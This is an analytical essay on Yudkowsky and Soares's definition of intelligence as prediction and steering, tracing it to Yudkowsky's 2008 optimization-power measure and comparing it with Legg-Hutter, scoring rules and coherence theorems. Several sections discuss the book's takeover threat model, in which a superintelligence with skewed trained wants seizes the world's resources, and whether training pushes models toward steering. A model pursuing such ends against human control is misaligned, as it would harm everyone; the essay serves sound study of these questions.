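# Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence as prediction and steering

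## What the definition says and what it does in the book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that intelligence is about "two fundamental types of work", namely "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering it" (p. 20). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, and Soares is its president. Both have spent years on the question of what happens if somebody builds a machine much smarter than people. They wrote the book for general readers, and they have to explain what they mean by intelligence before they can argue that such a machine would kill everyone.

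Driving to the airport involves both prediction and steering. The driver expects a sign for the terminal after the next bridge, and expects the ring road to be slow at five o'clock. These predictions are good if the driver gave a high probability, in advance, to what they then see. The driver doesn't need to think in numbers, or think about it at all. Steering means choosing actions that bring about a particular kind of outcome across varied obstacles, such as arriving before the flight leaves despite a closed road or an empty tank. Someone who can recite every sign along one route but can't handle a diversion predicts that route well but steers badly.

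Judging how well someone steered also requires knowing where they wanted to go. In the book's example, a driver who ends up at the supermarket has succeeded if they wanted groceries and failed if they wanted the emergency room. A prediction about a road sign can be checked without knowing the driver's destination.

Yudkowsky has used the airport example before. In an older essay on Read the Sequences, a website that collects his writing, he imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He can't predict which way the friend will go at each crossing. He compares this to watching a game played by Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. Yudkowsky can predict how the game will end because he knows Kasparov's goal, though he can predict little about how Kasparov will reach it. In 2008 he turned the idea into a measure called "optimization power", which is how unlikely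 an outcome that good would be by chance, expressed in bits.

### Why work and not parts

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare defining intelligence to defining an engine. A physicist asked what an engine is might start by pointing to examples, such as a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel, but not a rock. If pressed for a definition, the physicist might offer "anything that converts non-mechanical energy into mechanical energy". This describes what engines do and almost nothing about their insides, because hamster muscle and an electric motor have so little in common. Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence is likewise defined by the work it does. That definition would be empty if they had not already specified the work as prediction and steering.

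They support this with two cases that are nothing like a brain. The first is the stock market, which predicts within the narrow domain of short-term share prices. Microsoft's price today is a decent guide to its price tomorrow, and if the company reports its earnings tomorrow, a high price today suggests that the news will be good. The market can predict this way because anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by trading against it, and the trade helps correct the price. Some people do beat the market on a single company, as Warren Buffett did when he invested in Bank of America during its troubles in 2011 and made twelve billion dollars in six years. But someone who knew better than the market about most companies, most of the time, would become extremely rich very quickly, and since nobody does, they infer that nobody knows that much. They add that prices still move, and that today's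 price is the least bad guess about tomorrow's because the prospect of a rise roughly balances the prospect of a fall.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate steering with Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat. Whatever the opponent tries, short of switching the program off, the game ends with the opponent's king in checkmate. One can be sure of that result without knowing which moves Stockfish will play. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (AI Frontiers, 2025) notes that Yudkowsky and Soares reason about superintelligence in the same way, since they are confident that it would win but decline to guess how.

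Neither example is purely prediction or purely steering. Stockfish looks ahead through possible replies, which is prediction of a sort. Markets also direct resources toward some uses and away from others, as Reason magazine's reviewer points out in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, so by the book's definition they steer too. I doubt Yudkowsky and Soares would mind, because prediction and steering are kinds of work, and one system can do both.

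The examples rule out defining intelligence by its components. A market has no "gears that implement a spark of desire", in the supplement's phrase, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to require such gears, or a learning module, or a deliberation module. They also ask readers to set aside consciousness, book learning and likeness to humans when they read the words "artificial intelligence". On this usage, a machine that felt nothing and could not converse would still be intelligent if it predicted events and achieved its goals, while a learned person who could do neither would not rate highly.

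### From intelligence to superintelligence

The book uses "superintelligence" only for a mind that far outdoes every person at "almost every sort of steering and prediction problem". Yudkowsky and Soares include only problems where there is room to do substantially better than people do. This excludes noughts and crosses, which a careful child already plays perfectly.

The most important words in the definition are "almost every". Stockfish steers a chessboard better than any human, but it is nowhere near a superintelligence because it can steer nothing else. So the definition needs some notion of breadth. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, another page of the supplement, compares Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Deep Blue could not even play draughts. A variant of AlphaGo's algorithm broke records at chess,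 and the same algorithm excelled at Atari video games, so it was more general, though it still could not have fetched milk from a shop. Yudkowsky and Soares call an intelligence more general if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments. They admit that they cannot quantify environments or challenges in a way that would make this a formal definition, and that they are "unsatisfied too".

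Yudkowsky and Soares offer the rule of thumb of asking how much something learns rather than how much it knows. Alice, new in town, memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her regular trips, but when the task changes, Beth can find her way to places she has never been, avoid the rush hour and perhaps lay out the streets of another town.

In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it doesn't matter that nobody can measure breadth. It may be pointless to ask whether I am smarter than my sister if I compose better music and she writes better novels, but the comparison is easy if she is better at two thousand things and I am better at one. Their case requires only that AI systems come to surpass people at skills of immense practical importance. This works well enough at the extremes, but the definition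 gives no way to tell whether a system far ahead of people at many things and behind them at others has crossed the line.

In the rest of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue roughly that nothing in physics prevents machines from surpassing brains at both prediction and steering, and that machines start with advantages such as speed and the ability to copy themselves. In their view, training a system until it succeeds at hard tasks also makes it want things, in the sense that it reliably pushes toward an outcome and adapts to obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. But training shapes those wants only indirectly, so they will not be the ones its makers intended. In the book's analogy, as AI Frontiers retells it, natural selection favoured humans who sought out energy-rich food, and the result was a species that likes sweetness and now satisfies that liking with sucralose, which contains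 no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence with similarly skewed wants would use the world's resources for its own ends, without malice, and that people would lose the struggle to stop it.

### What a stipulation can settle

All of those steps are claims about real machines, and the definition supports none of them. When Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as prediction and steering, they are stating how they will use the word. Nobody can refute such a statement, and for the same reason it isn't evidence of anything. Similarly, the physicist's account of an engine covers fusion rockets but leaves open whether anyone will ever build one.

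A stipulation can still be useful, because it can make other claims definite enough to be wrong. It is easier to know what would count against "AI will predict and steer better than any person at almost everything" than what would count against "AI will become smarter than us". A stipulation can also mislead readers if they accept a premise with one meaning in mind and the conclusion depends on another. One way to check for this is to replace the word with its full definition wherever it occurs. If "superintelligence" is replaced with "a machine that predicts and steers far better than any human at almost everything", the steps above read much the same and need exactly as much support.

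The reviewer for Reason thinks the definition does real harm because it puts understanding and acting under one word. The reviewer argues that Yudkowsky and Soares thereby make every sufficiently intelligent system a "world-shaping agent" by definition, turning what should be a hypothesis about certain kinds of AI into a tautology. Yet an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps predicts commuting times without clearing any traffic.

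I think this is right about the word "superintelligence" but wrong about the argument. The definition does imply that a superintelligence steers, since a system that could not steer would not qualify. It does not imply that every good predictor steers. Yudkowsky and Soares's own market example counts as intelligent, in its narrow domain, for its predictions alone, and Google Maps could too. The definition also does not imply that anyone will build a superintelligence, or that it would steer toward a terrible outcome. Their institute, MIRI, also treats the link to goals as empirical. It writes that artificial superintelligence is "very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behavior", a hedge that would make little sense if the link were true by definition. Reason's examples do bear on whether improving a predictor tends to produce a steerer, which is a separate question that a definition cannot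 settle.

### Davies's objection

Oscar Davies, who writes about AI and the philosophy of mind, argues more bluntly that the definition is circular. *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty* (Davies 2025) argues that the explanations of "predicting" and "steering" are so vague that intelligence becomes more or less the ability to do the sorts of things computers do. Calling computers intelligent would then mean only that "computers can do what computers can do".

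If that were the definition, no computer could fall short of it, but Yudkowsky and Soares keep pointing out computers that do. Deep Blue could not steer a car to the shop. They write in the book that o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer systems have long since overtaken, was in some important sense "shallow" beside a human twelve-year-old. The definition also covers people and markets, not only computers. So the charge of tautology fails, though I can see why someone would make it, since "prediction" and "steering" are broad words that can be stretched to cover almost any achievement. The definition covers scientific discovery too, but it gives no reason to think that a machine will be any good at it.

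Davies also finds it odd that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence while calling humanity's knowledge of its workings "dismal". The engine comparison answers this objection. People built steam engines for a century before anyone had a decent theory of heat, and they knew what the engines were for. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as a natural phenomenon that science is only beginning to understand, which is compatible with knowing what it accomplishes.

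In a revised version of the review, Davies adds the objection that Yudkowsky and Soares neither identify nor cite the "various formal results" that, according to their supplement, back up the division into prediction and steering. Davies is mistaken. The phrase appears near the top of *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, and further down the same page they discuss logarithmic scoring, a way of grading forecasts, and name the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem, which concerns consistent choice under risk. A note refers readers to Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* for the mathematics of scoring. Davies could fairly have made the weaker complaint that neither result proves that intelligence *is* prediction and steering. No theorem could prove that, since it is a choice about how to use a word. At most, the results give a reason to think that the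 division is natural.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not insist on the word "intelligence". They believe their usage matches how AI researchers typically think, but say anyone is welcome to define the word differently in another context, because "Words are just words". Davies could reserve it for original thought, and the book's claims about machines that predict and steer would be just as likely to be true.

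I think Davies's real disagreement is about machines. He argues that AI systems find correlations in data, and that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that success at tasks with fixed goals and datasets, such as chess or predicting protein structure, carries over to work that has neither, such as science. One reader replied under the review that this attacks a straw man, since the book is about what happens *if* someone builds a superintelligence and doesn't claim to explain how to build one. Another reader answered that Yudkowsky and Soares also want a worldwide halt to the research, which makes sense only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. The second reader has a point. The definition is enough to state the "if" in the title, but the case for a halt also needs evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving.

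## The 2008 measure of optimization power

Yudkowsky was already writing about steering in October 2008. *Measuring Optimization Power* opens with a remark from the previous day's essay. If he thinks someone is a powerful intelligence, and knows something about what they want, he predicts that they will "steer reality into regions that are higher in" their preference ordering. The essay then proposes a way to quantify how well they do this.

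The calculation needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worse to better by the agent's own standard. It also needs a measure over the outcomes, meaning a rule for how much of the space of possibilities each one takes up. If there are finitely many outcomes and chance favours none of them, each simply counts as one. Take the outcome the agent achieved, count every outcome that ranks at least as high (including that one), and divide by the total. This share is the size of the target the agent hit. Yudkowsky then takes the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal, which gives a figure in bits:

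OP(x) = log₂(N / n)

Here N is the number of possible outcomes and n is the number that rank at least as high as x, the outcome achieved. When some outcomes are more likely than others, n/N is replaced by the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as x by chance.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and an agent brings about the 4th best. Four outcomes are at least that good, so the optimization power is log₂(1024/4) = 8 bits. The very best outcome would have given 10 bits and the worst would have given none. A second, independent result of the same kind adds another 8. There are 1,048,576 possible pairs of results, only 16 of them do at least as well on both counts, and log₂(1,048,576/16) = 16. (The sum is exact only if a pair has to match on both counts. If the agent ranks pairs by adding the two placings, a 1st and a 7th are as good as two 4ths, 28 pairs qualify,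 and the score is about 15.2 bits.)

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

### Working out what a system wants

The formula takes the preference ordering as given, but an observer usually has to infer it from behaviour and can easily cheat by choosing an ordering that fits the outcome. For example, after thirty coin tosses, anyone can claim that a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, which would count as 30 bits of optimization.

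As a safeguard, Yudkowsky requires the claim to improve the observer's predictions enough to justify the added complexity of assuming an extra mind with its own preferences. The observer uses some of the evidence to guess what the mind wants and some to guess how powerful it is, then predicts what will happen next from the two guesses. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, written later the same month, he gives the example of a lottery that "wanted" six particular numbers to win on one particular day. That hypothesis is as complicated as the draw it explains, and it does not help predict the next draw.

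If a coin always lands heads, an observer can predict just as much from "the coin always comes up heads" as from "the coin always wants to come up heads", and the first is simpler. Calling something an optimizer improves predictions when an observer can't foresee the steps but can foresee a narrow result, as with Kasparov's games or the friend's drive to the airport. Whether something is worth describing as an optimizer therefore depends partly on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that a powerful enough mind might model human brains like the moving parts of a machine and have no need to mention what people want.

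He also writes that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter correctly objected that the measure gives only the chance of doing at least this well without an optimizer, while the strength of the evidence also depends on how likely the result would be with one. If any optimizer in the area would certainly achieve 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence that there isn't one, even though a result at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

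### Efficient cross-domain optimization

The day after proposing the measure, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization power was one part of this definition, and each of the two adjectives excludes some powerful optimizers.

Deep Blue, beavers, bees and tigers all lack breadth as optimizers. Deep Blue could optimize only chessboards. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither can do the other's job, while a person who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. A tiger steers better than a falling asteroid because it follows you if you run and waits at the bottom if you climb a tree, but it has no defence against poisoned meat, which it cannot learn about.

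Evolution has breadth, since it produced both the bee and the beaver. But it gets its results by actually running millions of experiments. Yudkowsky cites the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that one graduate student can achieve in an hour what a billion years of evolution could not. He added "efficient" to his definition to exclude evolution, and suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used.

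The same text also defines intelligence as "computationally-frugal cross-domain future-steering", so it already used the book's word "steering". It also explains why breadth matters so much in a conflict. If Kasparov had been allowed to beat Deep Blue by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. That takes very little optimization compared with searching hundreds of millions of chess moves a second, but Deep Blue could not have foreseen or resisted it.

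Yudkowsky's institute kept using the formula for years. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used it almost unchanged, adding only that the agent optimizes the world and that its own preferences set the standard. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) rebuilt it in three steps, starting with the ability to steer the future into regions that rank high in a preference ordering, then adding generality, then efficiency. He wrote that he had invented the definition for other purposes, and that the narrowness of a target does not correspond very directly to most of what history records. He thought "that sort of smartish stuff coming out of brains" might serve better for discussing whether AI could rapidly improve itself.

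### Legg and Hutter's definition

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published a close relative a year earlier. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) collects definitions from psychologists, looks for what they share, and concludes that intelligence is the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The two authors then turn this into mathematics. An environment sends the agent observations and rewards, the agent responds with actions, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Its score is

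Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Deep Blue does superbly in one fairly complex environment and badly in nearly all the others, and its score is very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations.

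In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky quotes Legg and Hutter's definition along with several others from AI researchers. He says Lenat and Feigenbaum's is closest to his own, except that his measures in bits. They define intelligence as the ability to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like an immense search space. Yudkowsky's definition differs from Legg and Hutter's in two important ways. Legg and Hutter supply the goal from outside, as a reward, so every agent takes the same test. Yudkowsky scores each agent by its own preferences, which suits an AI whose goals nobody chose but requires someone to find out what those preferences are. They also disagree about whether efficiency should count. Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits to a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". By their reasoning, a rat that could learn and solve problems as well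 as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

Legg and Hutter's definition is still in use. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses it among the candidates for a definition that covers both humans and machines. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports including a wide range of environments but rejects giving extra weight to simple ones. That weighting is a choice, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of agents can change with the computer they use to measure program length. Critics soon noticed a similar weakness in Yudkowsky's measure.

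### Wealth, time and trials

The economist Robin Hanson commented that he couldn't yet see what distinguished optimization power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits, and that the next day's essay would deal with this. That essay's answer was the efficiency clause, since a rich fool may achieve an unlikely goal, but only by spending a great deal.

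Hanson objected that dividing by resources made little sense to him and suggested a production function, which economists use to relate output on a task to the various inputs. Yudkowsky admitted that the division was "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion arithmetic operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios match, but the second mind may be much better designed. He said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which whoever does better with the same resources is more intelligent and some pairs cannot be compared. A partial ordering does not give intelligence a number, but it is enough to rank human engineers above evolution, because engineers given 3.85 billion years would produce far better designs.

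Resources can also be hard to recognise. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who gains more optimization power than Einstein by learning a single fact, the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made a similar observation in June 2012 about an idiot king and a brilliant peasant, but didn't count it against the measure because he wanted to know how powerful a system actually is. That seems reasonable for assessing a threat, but anyone who defends the measure this way as a definition of intelligence has to accept Hanson's point.

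Several commenters complained that the measure also ignores time and the number of trials. One critic, commenting on Armstrong's earlier post *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), argued that exhaustive search, which tries every possibility, would get the highest possible score. Another participant replied that the outcome already reflects the time taken. An AI that will be smashed in a year scores zero if its exhaustive search has produced nothing by then. This reply works for a whole system with particular hardware and a deadline, but it leaves an algorithm on its own without a score. Dovetail, a research group that studies optimization, now reserves the term "optimization power" for optimization per unit time, by analogy with power in physics.

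### Unlikely compared with what?

The number of bits depends on what would have happened by chance, which people can define in different ways. Armstrong described an agent whose goal is to print the smallest possible non-negative integer. Printing 0 counts as about 33 bits if the printer is limited to ten digits and about 66 if it is limited to twenty, though the problem is no harder.

A commenter named Toby posed two tasks to Yudkowsky. The first is to output ten million bits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Vastly more strings qualify, so success scores lower, yet this task takes skill, while a few lines of code can do the first. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program immediately, and that someone who guessed at random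 and was told only "right" or "wrong" would find it harder than the song. He thought impressiveness was a more complicated notion, to be built on top of optimization power. His answer is consistent, but it means that the bits track difficulty only for a random guesser.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post, replaces the bare count with a default distribution, meaning what one would expect if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Two bits then mean that the default chance of doing this well was one in four. This is an improvement, since getting a taco should count for more in a desert than in Berkeley. But as a commenter pointed out, someone still has to say how likely a taco is in each place, which is most of the original problem. The same commenter imagined two adjacent buttons, one that brings about the best world you can conceive of and one that gives you a taco.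 Pressing the first shows vastly more optimization power, even though it is no harder than pressing the second.

### How much better?

A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. In Yudkowsky's own example, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it correctly counts as only one bit, the same as winning a coin toss. Armstrong raised the opposite case, an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Such an AI would be nothing to fear. Commenters replied that this is a fact about the problem. If half of all solutions are already 99% as good as the best, one bit gets nearly all of the possible value and a hundred more add almost nothing. That's fair, but it means that an AI's bits don't measure the size of its effect on the world.

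The problem gets worse under uncertainty. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a 2024 post, compares an agent that gets either the best or the third-best outcome with one that gets either the second or the fourth. A ranking alone isn't enough to determine which agent did better on average. The natural remedy is a utility function, a numerical scale of outcomes that also fixes how they trade off under risk. Yudkowsky had mentioned this option in 2008.

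Combining such a scale with bits has proved awkward. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries a score based on the share of expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Adding a very bad outcome with zero probability changes this score. The post says this can make the score arbitrarily low, but it actually raises the score. With two equally likely outcomes worth 1 and 0, achieving the better one scores 0 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth minus a million raises the score very close to the 1 bit that the plain ranking gives.

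In a follow-up that August, the same writers listed six formal properties they wanted and proved that any measure with all six is expected utility on some chosen scale. Yudkowsky's measure lacks three of them. For example, if three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4, getting the 3 for certain scores about 0.58 bits. A coin toss between the 0 and the 4 scores about 0.79 bits on average, though its expected value is only 2. Alex Altair, who leads the work at Dovetail, considers this less of a problem. He thinks optimization only means moving up an ordering, and that agents need utilities when they have to choose between gambles.

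### What had changed by 2025

In the 2008 definition, prediction is mostly something the observer does. An agent presumably has to predict in order to optimize well, but that isn't part of the definition. By 2025, prediction had become half of the main definition, which no longer included efficiency or a measurement in bits. Breadth had moved into the definition of superintelligence.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about what a definition is for when he gave up the number. In 2008 he wanted a quantity, which he compared to the lift an aircraft designer has to calculate. But even then he admitted that nobody could compute optimization power for a real-world problem, so the 2025 book loses little that anyone could have used. Dropping the number also avoids the disputes over baselines and rankings, which are about how to calculate a score. Hanson's question is harder to avoid. Without the efficiency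 clause, a rich fool can steer better than a poor person with a good plan, and the 2025 wording doesn't distinguish wealth from intelligence.

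## Why prediction has one target and steering has many

Yudkowsky and Soares gave up measuring steering in bits, but they still think prediction can be measured. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that there is roughly one good way to grade a forecast, so minds that predict well end up agreeing. Steering has no common target, because two equally skilled minds may aim for different outcomes. The mathematics supports this contrast, but it requires more conditions than the supplement mentions.

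### Grading a forecast

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance. The simplest way to score them is by the probability they gave to the actual outcome. An honest forecaster scores 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't, which averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64 because they leave out the last term.) Someone who reports 100% scores 1 or 0, which averages 0.80. An AI trained on this score would learn to claim certainty about whatever it found most likely.

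Logarithmic scoring removes the temptation to exaggerate. The forecaster earns the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and confidence in something false scores far below 0. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who honestly reports 80% averages 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50, while reporting 99% averages about −0.93. Reporting q averages 0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q), and 80% is the best report because the slope of this average, 0.8/q − 0.2/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.8.

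Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. The logarithmic score is proper, and so is the Brier score, which weather forecasters often use. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

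| Report, when the real chance is 80% | Probability given to the truth | Logarithmic score | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.50 | 0.160 |
| 99% | 0.79 | −0.93 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity | 0.200 |

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the logarithm because it gives the same total however someone divides up a question. Say a forecaster gives 80% to a blue sky and, if the sky is blue, 90% to dry ground, which implies 72% for "blue and dry". If both turn out true, the score is the same whether the examiner asked one question or two, because ln 0.8 + ln 0.9 = ln 0.72. The Brier score lacks this property, and among smooth rules that depend only on the probability given to what happened, only the logarithm has it.

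The choice of rule still matters when no forecaster is perfect. Suppose nine of ten events happen, and Ann gave each event a probability of 99.9% while Ben gave each 60%. Ben wins under logarithmic scoring, with a total of −5.5 to Ann's −6.9, because Ann's one miss was so confident. But Ann wins under the Brier score, where lower is better, with 1.0 to Ben's 1.8. Proper rules have the same target, the true probabilities, but can differ on which of two forecasters came closer to it. This weakens the supplement's claim that "predictions can be scored objectively", but only slightly, because either rule gives a forecaster the same reason to be honest.

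### When good predictors agree

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if two minds start with the same information, their predictions will tend to converge as they get better at predicting. Their example is an AI that predicts the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky. Almost any method that works will predict a sky that is blue, grey or dark, and none will predict a plaid one.

Shared information isn't quite enough to make forecasters agree. Suppose two forecasters watch a coin land heads 8 times in 10. One started with no opinion about the coin and now gives heads a 75% chance on the next toss. The other started out confident that the coin was fair, as if from seeing a hundred evenly split tosses, and now gives heads 53%. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Plenty of data would nearly remove the disagreement: after 8,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, they would give 80.0% and 79.7%. But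 someone who began by ruling out a biased coin entirely would still give 50%, and for many important questions, such as how a new kind of war would go, there isn't that much data.

More computing power doesn't close this gap either. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that, with more computation, would get closer to the best answer given its starting assumptions and data. They point out that this answer can be wrong if the assumptions are bad or there is too little data.

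Convergence also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier proposal for the same system, mentions election forecasts that influence the election. If enough voters follow a trusted forecaster, "she will win" and "she will lose" might each come true once published, so accuracy would be no reason to prefer one to the other. The paper proposes having the system forecast what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no influence.

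A limited mind also has to choose which questions to work on. A farmer and a pilot can both predict the weather very well, while the farmer knows about soil moisture and the pilot about crosswinds. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats a world model, the internal representation a system uses to predict what will happen, as capturing only what matters for its purpose. Good predictors therefore converge on the answer to a question if both have worked on it, they share enough evidence, and neither has ruled out the truth. Their goals partly determine which questions they work on.

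### Why the destination stays free

Generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled and agree about the facts. Suppose both think an attack has a 60% chance of success, and each scores victory for their own side as 1 and defeat as 0. The attack is then worth 0.6 to the attacker and 0.4 to the defender. If each thinks a truce is worth 0.5, the attacker should fight and the defender should hope for the truce. Better intelligence reports might change the 60% estimate, but neither general can learn from any report which side ought to win.

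Those scores come from a utility function, and the best-known reason for using one is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a known probability for each. An agent's preferences match the ranking of lotteries by expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
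- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X to Y when someone mixes each with the same chance of some third lottery.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

None of the four axioms depends on what the outcomes are. Someone who satisfies them while trying to win a war would still satisfy them after swapping victory and defeat throughout their preferences. This is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they call the utility function "a completely free parameter".

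They also write that, by this theorem, anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by probabilistic beliefs plus a utility function. But von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, so the part about beliefs belongs to a different theorem, by the statistician Leonard Savage. He derived beliefs and utilities together from preferences alone. Roughly, if you would rather win a prize when it rains than win the same prize when it's dry, you are treating rain as more likely, and enough choices like this determine a specific probability. Savage's axioms are demanding, and his result describes only an agent's choices, so it doesn't show that the agent has separate parts for predicting and wanting.

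Yudkowsky and Soares use Aesop's fox to show why a mind might still do well to keep prediction and steering separate. The fox jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and decides they were probably sour. Later a rabbit who can jump higher offers to fetch them for almost nothing, and the fox refuses. If he wanted the grapes, he should have paid the rabbit, and if he didn't, he wasted his energy jumping. His failure at steering has changed his prediction about how the grapes taste. A fox who didn't care for grapes and walked past them would have been perfectly efficient, so the fable contains no advice about what to want.

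### Coherence without goals

Some people go further and use these theorems to argue that a very capable AI won't throw away things it values, so it must maximise expected utility, and therefore it will pursue goals in the world. Critics dispute both the first and last steps of this argument.

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) attacks the first step. Nothing in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about agents losing what they value. People usually argue for that part with a "money pump", a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standard. Thornley's main example concerns completeness. Someone might be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against their lost wedding album, even if a dollar were added to either one. They might swap the egg for the album, then the album for the same egg minus a dollar, and end up poorer. But they can avoid this by never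 accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. That policy never makes them act against a preference, so an agent can be hard to exploit without having a utility function.

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) disputes the last step. Shah argues that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that awards 1 whenever it does exactly what it was going to do in that situation, and 0 otherwise. Since any behaviour fits this description, it doesn't show whether a system has goals in the ordinary sense. Shah adds that a machine could understand the world very well, including how to change it, and never act on that knowledge. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that is a fact about builders, and theorems about preferences don't establish it.

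The best reply is Grace's (2021) *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, which accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour but argues that it makes some behaviour more likely. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. Somebody could invent a utility function that these purchases maximise. But if the program really values gym access and money, and weighs them inconsistently, it is paying an extra dollar for nothing. The program, its makers or its competitors then have a reason to fix or replace it, and the repaired version will probably pursue gym access and money more effectively and is unlikely to want to twitch instead.

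This answers Shah if the question is what advanced AI will probably be like, which is the more useful question. But Grace starts with a system that already has something like preferences, and says the argument may not apply to one that doesn't. She also doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. None of this limits which destinations an agent can steer toward. Thornley's agent, which can't rank some outcomes, has if anything more freedom than the theorem allows.

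### Does better prediction bring steering?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a superintelligence could be made safer by building it only to predict, because prediction at that level requires steering. Predicting the physical world requires inventing theories, designing experiments and carrying them out. An experimenter who discovers halfway through building the apparatus that it needs stronger magnets has to change the plan. They also think that thinking itself involves steering, because a good thinker has to choose which thoughts to have and in what order.

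Reason's reviewer had already argued that the definition merges understanding with acting and so assumes its conclusion. The reviewer answers that the need for experiments "doesn't unite prediction and steering" and only means that systems which can't act can't make certain predictions. A weather model that can run experiments will predict better than one that can't, but it still won't control the weather.

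The reviewer is right that steering a laboratory isn't the same as steering the world, and choosing which equation to try next is even less like it. Yudkowsky and Soares give a good reason to expect some steering wherever there is excellent prediction, but they don't show that the steering has to aim at anything beyond a better answer. Still, the weather example understates how much steering prediction can require. A machine that must get equipment, money and people's cooperation to settle a hard question has to steer much more than a thermometer, even if its only target is the answer.

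The reviewer is less convincing in calling large language models "prediction without steering". That describes the first stage of training, in which a model reads existing text and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each next word. Its outputs cannot change that text. In later stages, developers let the model write its own answers and reward the ones that people approve of or that complete a task. The model still produces a probability for every word, but the meaning of that probability changes. During the first stage, 80% on "yes" is a good forecast if the text continues with "yes" four times in five. After the later stages, it means that the model will answer "yes" four times in five, because answering that way has tended to be rewarded. Bengio and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that such training explicitly rewards outputs for their "downstream effects", and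 so creates pressure toward outputs that steer.

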